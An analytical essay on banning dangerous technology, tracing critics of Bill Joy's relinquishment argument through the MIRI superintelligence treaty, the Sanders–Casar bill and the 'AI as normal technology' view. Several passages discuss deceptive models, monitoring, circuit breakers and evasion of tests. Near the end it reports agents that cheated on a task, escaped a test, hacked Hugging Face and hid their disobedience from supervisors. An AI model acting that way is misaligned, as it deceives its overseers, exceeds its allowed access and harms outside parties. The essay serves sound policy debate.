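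The more serious part of the objection is that if responsible people stop working in a field, they may not know how to protect anyone from those who continue. Max More compared partial relinquishment to unilateral disarmament and wanted open societies to speed up so that they would have the best knowledge for defending themselves. The journalist Virginia Postrel made the point more calmly in Reason's *Joy, to the World*. She wrote that the United States had given up biological weapons but had not closed its Centers for Disease Control or stopped vaccinating its soldiers. She wanted many different ways to recover from hazards because nobody can foresee them all.

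In his interview with Walker, Joy demanded that defence be perfect. That standard is too high for extinction, the disaster he cared about most. A vaccine that arrives late and protects most people is a poor defence against an epidemic, but it may be enough to prevent extinction. Joy seems to have accepted some of this by 2005, when he and Kurzweil proposed a programme of virus defences. He could still argue that research on defence often produces the knowledge an attacker needs, and that Max More's plan to go faster would produce a great deal of that knowledge.

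### Patients, inspectors and mere survival

Kurzweil also objected on moral grounds, asking whether anyone would tell millions of people with cancer that all bioengineered treatments were cancelled because somebody might one day misuse the same technology. Joy could reply that he had never proposed cancelling all of them, and the last step on his *Washington Post* list was much narrower. But he had not said where he would draw the line, so patients could not know which treatments they would lose.

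Max More called relinquishment "ethically appalling". He compared Joy's reasoning to Pascal's Wager, the argument that people should believe in God because belief requires little sacrifice and might win them eternal happiness. Max More thought Joy had likewise made his own option seem to demand little. He thought global relinquishment had practically no chance of success and would leave billions of people to suffer illnesses that the new technologies might cure. He described ageing and death as a "serial extinction" that people overlook because it happens to one person at a time.

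Up to this point the disagreement is largely factual, and someone who thought relinquishment had a decent chance of success could accept most of Max More's values and still side with Joy. But More also said that relinquishment would not necessarily be the right choice even if it improved the odds of survival, because he valued the search for knowledge and the transcending of human limits above mere survival. No evidence about enforcement could change his mind on that. The obvious reply is that people must survive to search for knowledge. There is also a question of consent, because a researcher who takes this gamble takes it for everyone else too, including people who would much rather survive.

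Critics who called relinquishment authoritarian objected to how it would have to be enforced. Max More said that adding coercion would turn Joy's plan from a utopian fantasy into a "frightening dystopia", but left the details for another essay. Postrel wrote that with six billion potential developers, inspectors would have to keep constant watch on every garage, basement and bathroom on Earth. She noted that the American authorities could not even find a suspected abortion clinic bomber hiding in the hills of North Carolina.

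Joy had admitted that his plan would somewhat reduce people's privacy, but his critics' alternatives also involved surveillance. Kurzweil's programme included computer-assisted surveillance by the police, and he mentioned, without objecting, that intelligence agencies already searched telephone calls automatically for particular words. If one person could make a plague at home, governments would want to monitor homes whether or not they had banned the research. The privacy objection is weaker for AI as long as the dangerous work needs large data centres, because inspectors can visit those without entering anyone's home.

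### Judging an invention in advance

Michael Dertouzos, who ran the Laboratory for Computer Science at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, doubted that people could know enough to relinquish anything sensibly. His September 2000 column in MIT Technology Review, *Not By Reason Alone*, used examples from his own field. In 1963 computer scientists built machines that many people could use at once, to share the cost of a $2 million processor. In 1970 the US military funded the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, to avoid buying separate computers for its contractors. Both inventions succeeded because they let people share information, which nobody had planned. Dertouzos added that people still could not agree whether cars had been good for society on balance, even after decades of using them, so he saw no hope of judging an invention that did not exist yet.

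Kurzweil called this argument irrelevant. He wrote that nobody has to foresee every use of biotechnology to see the danger in every college laboratory being able to make self-replicating pathogens. That seems right, since one foreseeable catastrophe may be a good enough reason for a limit even if the rest of the future is hard to predict. But Dertouzos's examples of surprising benefits do show that a ban would also give up benefits nobody can list, so any estimate of what would be lost is likely to be too low.

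Someone who doesn't know whether a technology will do good or harm has no grounds for confidence in developing it, either. Joy could add that people can lift a mistaken ban but can't recall a replicator. Lifting the ban would not bring back people who had died for want of a treatment it had blocked, though, so this argument is only about the largest losses.

Dertouzos was also less humble about machine intelligence than his argument required. He wrote that faster chips would not make machines smarter, any more than moving your arms faster would make you brighter, and that he saw no technology on the research horizon that would lead to intelligent machines. Large numbers of faster chips turned out to be one of the main things that made machines smarter. In his later exchange with Kurzweil, he was more careful and said only that there was no basis for asserting that machine intelligence would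 or would not come.

Dertouzos advised people to "wait to find out" whether the dangers had any support beyond imagination, but to remain "ready to stop, when danger is imminent". So he accepted stopping in principle, but only at a very late stage, and he did not explain how people who are so bad at foresight would recognise an imminent danger in time.

Dyson objected to judging in advance on political grounds. He had debated Joy in January 2001 at the World Economic Forum in Davos, where the organisers asked him to take an extreme libertarian position to make the debate interesting. He agreed that the dangers were real, but he thought limits on scientific inquiry amounted to censorship. He cited the speech that the poet John Milton addressed to the English Parliament in 1644 against the licensing of books. Writing in a century when religious doctrines started wars, Milton accepted that books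 could do terrible harm, but he wanted the authorities to punish a harmful book "thereafter", once it had done some damage. Dyson suggested replacing "book" with "experiment". Milton also argued that sin and virtue are made of the same matter, so removing one removes the other, which is a moral version of the entanglement argument.

In the 1970s, biologists stopped certain gene-splicing experiments for ten months while they worked out safety rules, then forbade the most dangerous ones outright. Dyson, in the same article in which he cited Milton, called this a shining example of responsible citizenship. But the biologists acted before anybody was hurt, and under Milton's rule they would have continued until there was an outbreak. Dyson could reply that they restrained themselves, without a government censor. His objection would then be to who imposes a limit, and perhaps to how long it lasts,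 rather than to imposing one in advance.

### Brakes that Joy did not see

Joy described technology as a juggernaut without brakes. In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (2000), Brown, who was chief scientist at Xerox, and Duguid, a social researcher at Berkeley, replied that he saw nothing to restrain it because he looked only at the technology and left people out. They argued that governments, courts, markets, professional bodies and protest movements all shape what people do with an invention.

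Nuclear power was the main example in Brown and Duguid's *Don't Count Society Out* (2001). In 1940 a physicist predicted that uranium would soon heat and light every home, and as late as 1974 experts expected the United States to have some 4,000 nuclear plants by the end of the century. It had about 100, because protesters, regulators, treaties and frightened neighbours had slowed the industry to a crawl. Genetically modified crops also seemed unstoppable in the late 1990s, but within about a year their makers faced consumer boycotts and lawsuits in several parts of the world, and Monsanto suspended its research on sterile seeds.

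Brown and Duguid also accused futurists of counting "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", treating every step after the first as trivial. Joy had gone from simulated nanomachines to runaway ones, and from self-copying molecules to a species of robots. They thought each of these was an enormous leap. They added that nothing replicates in isolation. A seaweed can overrun the Mediterranean if it finds a good niche and no predators, but they argued that artificial replicators would be fragile at first and would depend on special surroundings that people could control.

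These cases help Joy more than Brown and Duguid allowed. They listed the worried neighbours of Three Mile Island and Chernobyl among the forces that slowed nuclear power, so the public was partly reacting to accidents that had already happened. Joy was concerned with technologies whose first accident might leave no chance to react. Brown and Duguid also listed regulation and treaties, which are roughly the kind of limits he was asking for. Public resistance also does not necessarily fall on the most dangerous work. People boycotted modified food around 2000, while scientists later rebuilt the 1918 flu virus with much less resistance from consumers.

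In 2001 Brown and Duguid called for radically new institutions, like those invented in the early twentieth century and at the start of the atomic age. They thought warnings such as Joy's could be "self-unfulfilling", because people who hear them may act in time. But they also feared overreaction, and gave the example of the economist Thomas Malthus, who calculated that by 2000 population would have grown 256-fold and food production only ninefold. Population grew about sixfold and food production kept pace, but in the meantime his reasoning had helped to justify harsh laws against the English poor.

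Brown and Duguid's judgement of computers has held up poorly. They wrote that computer science was still about as far as ever from building a machine with the common sense, language and learning ability of a five-year-old, and that artificial life would remain a metaphor until it could do things like enter a debate or take a class. At a robotics conference in 2000, experts were asked to rate the possibility that robots would eventually displace people on a scale from zero to five, and their collective rating was zero. AI models now debate fluently and write most of the code at some of the companies that make them. Brown and Duguid's warning against skipped steps was sound for nanotechnology, where the steps were hard, but it misled them about language, where researchers eventually took those steps. People can't use the warning to tell beforehand which sort of technology they are dealing with.

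Some other rebuttals depended even more heavily on machines not becoming intelligent. The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord tried to show that Joy's argument about robots failed. In *Rebuttal to Reviews for 2005 AAAI Symposium on Machine Ethics*, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard complained that Bringsjord discussed the challenges of intelligent machines only to dismiss them, because he was very sceptical that such machines were possible. Such doubts were respectable in 2005 but offer little reassurance now. However, Joy's further step from an intelligent robot to a rival species remains as open to question as it was then.

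### The defence against computer viruses

Kurzweil cited the response to computer viruses as a success. When the viruses first appeared, people feared that more sophisticated ones would destroy the networks they infected. Instead, programmers developed what he called an immune system, and by 2000 he put the damage at much less than a tenth of 1% of the benefit of computers and communications, though he showed no calculation. He anticipated the objection that computer viruses rarely kill anyone. He replied that this is why people release them freely and others respond in a fairly relaxed way, and that the response to something lethal would be "vastly more intense".

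He has been right for 26 years on the narrow point that viruses would not destroy the internet, which has grown enormously since he wrote. But this kind of defence mostly works after the first infections. Programmers work out why a computer failed and send a repair over the same network that carried the virus, and the early victims lose only some files. An engineered disease would kill its early victims, and a vaccine takes far longer to make and distribute than a piece of software. A more intense effort would shorten that delay but not eliminate it.

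AI has made the contest between attackers and defenders less predictable, because a model that finds security holes can help attackers exploit them or help defenders close them first. The immune system Kurzweil described may well improve, but it now has to handle attacks that can change method midway. In 2001 Brown and Duguid could still point to a simpler defence, that users could always disconnect from the network or switch the computer off, but a hospital or a power company would find that much harder today.

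## The case for prohibiting superintelligence in advance

The idea of relinquishment survived the criticism of Joy, though for years it appeared mainly in academic surveys. *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk* (2014), by Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy, collected proposals for handling artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that works at human level in every kind of mental task. The proposals included outlawing AGI and restricting computer hardware. The idea of a halt reached a much wider public in March 2023, when more than 1,000 business leaders and researchers, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, signed the open letter asking for a six-month pause. Sanders quoted the letter in his earlier U.S. Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). The signatories wanted a pause that was "public and verifiable" and included "all key actors",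 and they asked governments to impose one if the laboratories did not agree quickly. The laboratories kept training larger models, and no government imposed a pause.

Like the 2023 letter, the *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025 does not try to ban existing AI, but it asks for a prohibition with no end date. Its supporters agree on little else. They include Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon, the retired military chief Mike Mullen and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, according to Andrea Miotti's September 2026 article *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*. Miotti runs ControlAI, a non-profit that has drafted its own ban for Congress. Some people who build AI also want a ban. The Los Angeles Times quotes Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind, who supports Sanders and Casar's bill and thinks the most likely outcome of the present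 course is "an existential catastrophe for humanity". Sanders cites polls in which 73% of Americans fear that AI could threaten human survival and 91% want safeguards, according to Інше ТВ's *Злиття з машинами вже триває* (2026), but neither figure measures support for a ban.

### From an unsolved problem to a ban

Advocates of prohibition argue that nobody can reliably make a superintelligence safe or check that it is, and that nobody could undo a failure. They also argue that nobody can tell beforehand which training run will produce a dangerous system. They conclude that developers in every country must stop well short of building one.

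Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, are the best-known proponents of the view that nobody can make superintelligence safe. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that building it with "anything remotely like current techniques" would lead to human extinction. MIRI's researchers write in *The Problem* (2024) that they expect an unprecedented catastrophe if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade.

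*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) argues for prohibiting superintelligence in advance because developers cannot reliably control how AI models behave. Engineers do not write a model's behaviour line by line. An automated process adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers or more until the model performs well. Nobody can predict from those numbers how the model will act in an unfamiliar situation, or edit them to give it a chosen goal. Developers already try to stop their models from lying to users and cheating at tasks, but keep failing. Scher and colleagues expect the problem to get much harder once a model is so capable that people could not recover from a mistake.

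Most researchers are less pessimistic. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, only 38% of respondents at leading AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more. Scher and colleagues reply that a 10% chance of extinction is enough, since nuclear regulators take strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. That is a good argument against carelessness, but it doesn't by itself favour a ban. Almost any alternative is better than superintelligence if it would almost certainly kill everyone, but if the risk is 10%, it matters a great deal how far careful development would reduce it and what dangers a ban would bring. Amodei has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong at 10 to 25%, and he opposes a pause.

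A more technical objection is that AI could do the safety research itself. Scher and colleagues answer that early AGI may not be good enough to solve the problem, while a more capable system would be more dangerous to rely on. Some models between these levels could still be capable enough to help and weak enough for people to supervise. Nobody has shown whether this middle range exists, and Scher and colleagues call it irresponsible to gamble on it.

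Dean Ball, of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, asked how anyone could prove a superintelligence safe without building one first. Marketing AI Institute reports that he expected a ban to end with governments setting up an official institution to build it, which he thought the worst possible way to do so because governments already have armies and police. Supporters of a ban can reply that engineers often predict from theory and small tests, and that if nobody can show in advance that superintelligence is safe, nobody should build it. This reply will satisfy people who are willing to forgo superintelligence. However, the 2025 statement includes a condition for lifting the ban, and Ball is right that it does not specify what evidence would meet that condition.

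### A failure that nobody could undo

Scher and colleagues think humanity could probably survive the disasters AI might cause while it remains a tool, including wars and engineered diseases, but they see no recovery from AI that can permanently disempower people. Such a system might kill people to stop them building a rival, or as a side effect of pursuing an unrelated goal. Miotti makes a more political argument. He calls superintelligence a threat to every nation's sovereignty because swarms of autonomous systems could overpower governments.

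*The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, published in Persuasion, is a critic's reply to Miotti. The critic considers the scenario of AI destroying humanity a staple of science fiction and suggests it becomes much more plausible if "destroy humanity" is replaced with "save humanity". Someone could use AI to design a deadly virus, he argues, but scientists could use the same AI to design a universal vaccine, and it might also help against asteroids or famine.

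The vaccine example shows that AI is useful, which Miotti accepts. It doesn't show that people could recover from losing control of a superintelligence, and developing a vaccine may not require superintelligence. Scher and colleagues also doubt that defences would be ready in time. Programmers may eventually be able to secure every essential computer system, but AI could probably attack those systems before the work was finished.

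The critic makes a better point when he questions why a machine would adopt goals of its own. Part of the answer is that developers train models to pursue goals through long tasks, and a model can do damage while pursuing a goal that people gave it. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face were looking for answers to an assignment, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*. But cheating on an assignment is far less serious than taking over the world, and the claim that AI will go that far is still a prediction.

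### Why stop so early?

If developers could predict which model would be dangerous, they could stop just before building it. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do than how much computing goes into them, but they say nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) calls on governments to act instead of waiting for another warning shot, meaning a limited accident that reveals a danger before it does its full harm.

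Nobody knows how far along current trends a model becomes able to escape control, so the fairly regular pace of AI progress is not a sufficient objection to prohibiting superintelligence in advance. Scher and colleagues rely on one such trend themselves, in which the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls to about a third each year because researchers find better methods. But they point out that this average hides jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brought about two years' worth of that progress on its own.

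They also want to stop early because once a model can cause a catastrophe, governments have to police everyone who runs it as well as everyone who trains a new one. In a June 2026 article for Persuasion, Miotti adds that training is visible today because it takes an industrial operation. Within a few years, better methods and smaller chips could make training possible without one, and terrorists might then be able to do it too.

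The last step of the argument is that every country has to stop. Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause, and that if both countries paused, somebody else would probably catch up in a couple of years. A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, argues that agreement should be possible because no state has an interest in a technology that nobody can control. That is true of governments that accept the first step of the argument, but a government that expects to control superintelligence has a very strong interest in getting it first.

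Miotti also rejects the slower pace that Amodei and other company heads want, saying it would do nothing about the threat of extinction. That claim seems too strong. Slowing down would achieve nothing if people learned nothing about safety in the extra time, but the MIRI treaty also assumes that researchers can use such time to solve the problem. Amodei hopes a year or two would help greatly, whereas Scher and colleagues think even five years might not be enough.

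### The MIRI treaty

Scher and colleagues published a full draft treaty in November 2025. The United States and China would lead it and at first be the only members of its Executive Council, which could act only if both agreed. A technical body would do the daily work, and either country could veto its decisions.

The draft sets its limits by the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run. Training above 10²⁴ operations would be illegal. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer would have to submit its code and data beforehand, use only methods on an approved list, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors on site. Anyone could train freely below 10²². People could keep using existing models, but could not train them further by more than 10²³ operations.

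These limits would prohibit training runs as large as some that developers have already completed. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, used about four times the training compute that would be legal. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit deliberately, because nobody knows where the danger begins and better methods would produce more powerful models within the same limit. The technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars. Even so, a hospital group in Brazil that wanted to train a medium-sized model would need permission from Washington and Beijing, and other governments could easily resent that.

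A cap on computing would gradually fail if research continued. At the current rate of improvement, a training run of 10²⁴ operations three years from now would achieve what takes 27 times as many today. Scher and colleagues therefore want governments to prohibit research that would make general AI more capable or help people evade the treaty. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they hope the ban can be narrow, and estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this work. The research ban is the part of the treaty closest to what Joy wanted, because it limits what people may try to find out.

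To enforce the cap, governments would gather AI chips into declared buildings that inspectors can visit. The rule would apply to any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Countries would have 120 days to find and move these chips, and would then have to update their registers at least every 90 days. The 16-chip threshold follows from the training limits. Sixteen H100s take about a week to perform 10²² operations, so a hobbyist is unlikely to exceed that limit by accident. The same chips would need about two years to reach 10²⁴.

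The treaty has no fixed end, and Scher and colleagues expect that it may have to last for decades. The conditions they suggest for lifting it include a record, several years long, of solving problems in alignment (making AI reliably do what people intend), an established consensus that the methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious AI project under global monitoring. That project looks a lot like the official institution Ball warned about. Scher and colleagues answer his wider fear of concentrated power by arguing that without a treaty perhaps one to ten people would control the first superintelligence, but their treaty postpones the problem more than it solves it.

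Researchers would also have to build their track record on models far weaker than the ones people worry about. They could study the 50 to 100 models that had passed 10²⁴ operations by mid-2025, and later ones, but success with these would be at best indirect evidence about superintelligence.

Scher and colleagues thought their plan would work if governments adopted it in 2025, but warned that delay could weaken it. They wrote that once AI can do a substantial share of AI research, governments will have to control what people do with existing models as well as the training of new ones. AI has since begun to do some of this work, and Claude now writes most of Anthropic's code. A government that signed the treaty today would probably need those more intrusive controls from the start.

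### The Sanders–Casar bill

Sen. Bernie Sanders introduced a bill for a national ban on artificial superintelligence in the Senate on 23 September 2026, and Casar introduced it in the House a day later. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office, says one reason for the bill is that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic all promised to stop or pause if their technology outgrew their safeguards, but none had taken meaningful steps to back up that promise.

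The bill would permanently ban developing and deploying superintelligence, and Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that the ban also covers acquiring and distributing it. The bill would separately halt certain dangerous abilities. In the sponsors' statement, reproduced in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, Casar names the ability to develop biochemical weapons and the ability of AI "to develop new AI instead of humans".

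The temporary pause described in The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* would apply to systems that took at least 10²⁵ operations to train, ten times the treaty's limit. Nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, and companies could not release any they were still holding back. Read literally, this would also stop a company from retraining a model already on sale to fix a fault, which seems a mistake in a safety law.

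The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had made its rules. Its length would therefore depend on how quickly the government hired people and wrote regulations. A president who disliked the law could prolong the pause by neglecting the department, or shorten it by approving weak rules. The treaty is better in this respect, because its conditions for lifting its limits concern safety.

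Afterwards, companies would need the department's permission to develop advanced models and its approval to deploy them. The department could order a company to alter a dangerous system, disable it or disconnect it from the internet, and would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. Certain company decision-makers, and individuals outside companies, would face the prison terms if they broke the law recklessly. Others could face a ten-year ban from the AI industry. A company could lose its authorisation to operate, along with the assets and intellectual property involved in the violation.

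An American law can't stop anyone in China, so the bill would commit the United States to seeking international agreements and using export controls. On 8 September, the British MP Alex Sobel introduced a similar bill, which Miotti calls the first in the world to prohibit superintelligence.

Both American bills were still in committee in early December 2026. They will lapse when the present Congress ends in January, but Sanders intends to revive his in the new one, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. Its chances have improved somewhat. The Democrats won both chambers in November, as Landes notes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, and Representative Yassamin Ansari, an original sponsor, wants the party to make it a priority from the first day. However, Trump has promised to encourage the technology,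 and overriding a veto would take two-thirds of both chambers.

### Would the ban cover models already on sale?

The sponsors have defined superintelligence in at least three ways. The summary that Sanders and Casar published on 3 September defines it to include any system whose abilities "match or exceed" those of humans "across a broad range of domains or tasks". When they introduced the bill three weeks later, they described a system that exceeds human performance "across most domains". Both definitions also include any system capable of disempowering humanity. On X, Sanders called superintelligence an artificial mind "smarter than any human" and able to operate beyond human control.

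The wording of 3 September would very probably make frontier models already on sale illegal. They write software, translate, answer legal questions and solve mathematical problems at least as well as most people, which is a broad range of tasks by any ordinary reading. The summary does not specify whether the comparison is with an average person or an expert, but even a comparison with experts would not exempt every model. The definition would already cover OpenAI's Astra model, released to customers the same day, if the company's president, Greg Brockman, was right to say that it could qualify as AGI.

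The wording at introduction is much narrower, because a model now has to exceed people in most domains. Current models probably fall outside it, though a prosecutor could argue otherwise. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced in November that he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, and Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* describes the demands for a ban that followed. But mathematics is only one domain, and whether AI exceeds people in most domains depends on how one divides up mental work. AI may reach a majority sooner if accounting, tax advice and auditing count as three domains rather than one. The list may also leave out running a business or raising a child.

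This matters because people could go to prison. To prove recklessness, prosecutors must show that someone knowingly took a serious risk of breaking the law, which is hard when engineers can't agree on what the law forbids. American courts can also strike down a criminal law that is too vague for people to follow.

The part about disempowering humanity is closer to what people fear, but nobody can test it directly. It might also apply sooner than the comparison with humans, because the swarm that Amodei fears could become dangerous enough to disempower humanity while still worse than people at many ordinary jobs.

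Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. The sponsors do say that models can already hack into computers, create new viruses and automate research. But they propose that the department supervise the removal of such dangerous abilities, and that only superintelligence be destroyed. An existing model would most likely stay on sale during the pause, frozen in its current form, and its developer might later have to remove some of its abilities. That would still heavily restrict a product people use every day, and go much further than the bill's title suggests.

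### What should a better line measure?

Comparison with human ability is a poor guide to danger. A system could outperform any doctor, lawyer or accountant and still do nothing except answer questions until somebody switched it off. Another could be useless at all three professions but dangerous because it was very good at breaking into computers and copying itself. Sanders's post on X described the danger better than the definition in his bill did, because it included escape from human control. A rival bill in Congress, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, also includes autonomy in its definition of superintelligence, according to Congress Docket's summary.

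A more useful definition would list a few dangerous abilities and set a level for each. Examiners could test whether a model can keep itself running on other people's computers, defeat attempts to shut it down, or carry an AI research project from first idea to a better model without help. These tests would not affect most medical and office software. But examiners can run them only on a model that at least partly exists, a weakness that supporters of a ban take seriously. Frequent tests during training would help, and the MIRI treaty would let its technical body inspect partly trained models and halt a run. Testing could still miss a sudden jump in ability between two tests, or a model that behaved differently when it detected a test.

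The amount of computing is the only one of these measures that officials can know before training starts, so it is worth keeping as a trigger for inspection, but it is a crude measure of danger. DeepSeek-R1 is far over the treaty's limit but at less than half the bill's threshold, while the Risk Evaluation Act starts at 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the treaty's maximum. A fixed threshold also goes out of date. At the current rate of improvement, the secretary of the new department would have to cut the bill's threshold by about two-thirds every year to keep it at the same level of ability, and each cut would bring more companies under the law.

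The MIRI treaty defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and presumes that anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission is trying to build it. This largely avoids disputes over definitions, because inspectors would never have to prove what a model could do. But a developer with a harmless model and too many chips would be treated like one with a dangerous model, unless the technical body had granted an exception.

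Lawmakers could also prohibit conduct, such as letting an AI design and train its successor with no human involved. Casar told reporters that the bill targets this process, according to Common Dreams. A company knows whether it is doing this, so nobody has to decide whether the model is superintelligent. But lawmakers would have to specify how much human involvement is enough, or a company could comply by having someone approve changes that nobody at the company had read.

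## The case against advance limits today

Opponents of advance limits would rather govern AI by its observable effects. They would act against frauds, attacks and accidents as these appear, and strengthen whatever AI might damage, so they don't need a definition of superintelligence. The fullest defence of this view is *AI as Normal Technology*, by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They also count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, and they expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades and under human control.

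### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between the invention of AI methods, the products companies build with them, and people's adoption of those products. Methods can improve suddenly, but products and habits change slowly. Factory owners gained little from electricity until they rebuilt their factories around production lines, and the gains hardly appeared in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

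Adoption is slowest where mistakes are most serious. A sepsis prediction tool from the company Epic did well in internal tests, then missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it partly relied on the diagnosis it was supposed to make. Narayanan and Kapoor expect failures like this, and the regulation that follows them, to keep adoption slow enough for institutions to adapt.

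Supporters of prohibition fear that a sufficiently capable system will gain power over people. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities will probably keep growing, but they would keep AI from getting too much power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. Engineers can give a program access only to what its task requires, install circuit breakers that halt it at a safety limit, and use simpler, more reliable systems to monitor it. They also expect a dangerous system to fail early. For example, a robot told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible might steal them, and its owner would switch it off long before anyone put it in charge of a factory.

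A deceptive system might behave well until it had more power. Narayanan and Kapoor call this an engineering problem, and point out that developers can look inside a model and use other AI to detect deception. That is reassuring only if these methods improve at least as fast as AI systems' ability to deceive.

### Resilience instead of restriction

Their main policy is resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. A request to a model for a persuasive email can look the same whether it comes from a marketer or a fraudster, so they would rely on email filters and safer browsers. They would screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials to protect against engineered diseases. These defences work whether or not the attacker uses AI.

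Narayanan and Kapoor oppose licences, bans on publishing model files and other limits on who can obtain powerful AI, an approach they call nonproliferation. They consider these limits brittle because a leaked model or a cheaper training method could defeat them, and a government that had relied on them might have neglected other protections. They also fear that the limits would concentrate AI in a few companies. If most products depend on a few models, one flaw exposes them all, much as worms once spread through computers running Windows. Only the companies' own researchers could then study the best models closely.

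How much a limit concentrates power depends on its form. Licensing only a few companies shields them from competition. A ban on superintelligence that applied to everyone would prevent anyone from having one, but it could preserve existing leads. Under the Sanders–Casar pause, for example, OpenAI and Anthropic could keep selling their large models, but a newcomer could not train one of the same size.

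Supporters of a slowdown answer that the race itself concentrates power. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a plan in which the United States and China would agree to a verified slowdown, and several companies in several countries would scale up over perhaps a decade instead of a year. That might stop one company from pulling far ahead, but whoever enforced the agreement would also gain considerable power.

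In 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor replied to the journalist Derek Thompson in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* Thompson agreed with them about jobs but thought AI's dangers were abnormal, because models acquire abilities that their developers did not foresee. Narayanan and Kapoor call a government intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts on anticipated harm, burdens people not directly responsible for it, and bypasses normal lawmaking. The Sanders–Casar bill has the first two features but not the third, since Congress would have to pass it.

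They concede that attackers don't have to wait for slow adoption, and that restricting access may give defenders a few extra months. They want that time used to secure hospitals, schools and power grids. But they admit that the US government has done little of this work, which is a serious problem for their policy. A government that fails to fund hospital security may not run a good licensing system either, but the defences they propose still won't protect anyone without funding.

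Restrictionists mainly object that resilience requires someone to still be able to recover. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI does immense harm by acting against its developers' or users' intent, a "speculative" risk. They mean that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle the question. Until then, they argue, a democracy should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that others can reasonably reject. They compare the risk to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, before further measurements resolved the uncertainty. But measuring the asteroid did not bring it any closer, whereas AI researchers may have to build more capable systems to find out whether they are dangerous.

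### The premises after the events of 2026

The premise of slow adoption has held up fairly well. Mint's column *Data-centre slowdown* reported in November that mainstream businesses were still moving slowly, and that the columnist's own bank had no chatbot able to sort out a funds transfer. It also mentions that OpenAI had released 722 manuscripts on 377 unresolved mathematical questions. Those manuscripts are harder to reconcile with Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI would far surpass people at relatively few real-world mental tasks. They could answer that mathematics is one of the few, because a computer can check a proof. More specifically, they also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If AI clearly does either, they should change their minds about how far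 human ability can keep up.

Recursive self-improvement would be a more direct challenge. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July conference talk, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework "unless and until" some discontinuity arrives, and named self-improvement as a possible cause. His team then tested how close self-improvement was in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, published by AI as Normal Technology in August. They gave AI agents six days to answer the main questions of two unpublished papers. The papers' human authors rejected both results, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6, according to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*. The agents gave up their most ambitious aims on the first day and left more than half their budget unspent.

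Narayanan's team acknowledged that two papers are a small sample and that the reviewers knew AI had done the work. But another test supports the same conclusion. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to discover a training technique as good as one that people had recently invented. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's gains.

Agents do better on shorter assignments. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents at OpenAI complete, without human help, 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours. Narayanan's team doubts that this will produce explosive progress, because the slowest part of a project limits the whole. If AI did half the work a hundred times faster, the project would still take just over half as long as before. If AI did 95% of the work at that speed, the project would go about 17 times as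 fast. The remaining human work therefore slows a project greatly only while it is a large share of the total. Newer models have replaced the ones that Narayanan's team tested, and Amodei says that progress has accelerated drastically since about the summer.

The attack on Hugging Face challenges a different premise, Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that AI's risks arise mainly from deployment. The attack began in a test inside the company that built the model. According to Axios, more than a thousand agents escaped and tried to hide their cheating while acknowledging to one another that they were disobeying their supervisors. They took wider access without earning it through a record of good behaviour, as the paperclip robot would have to.

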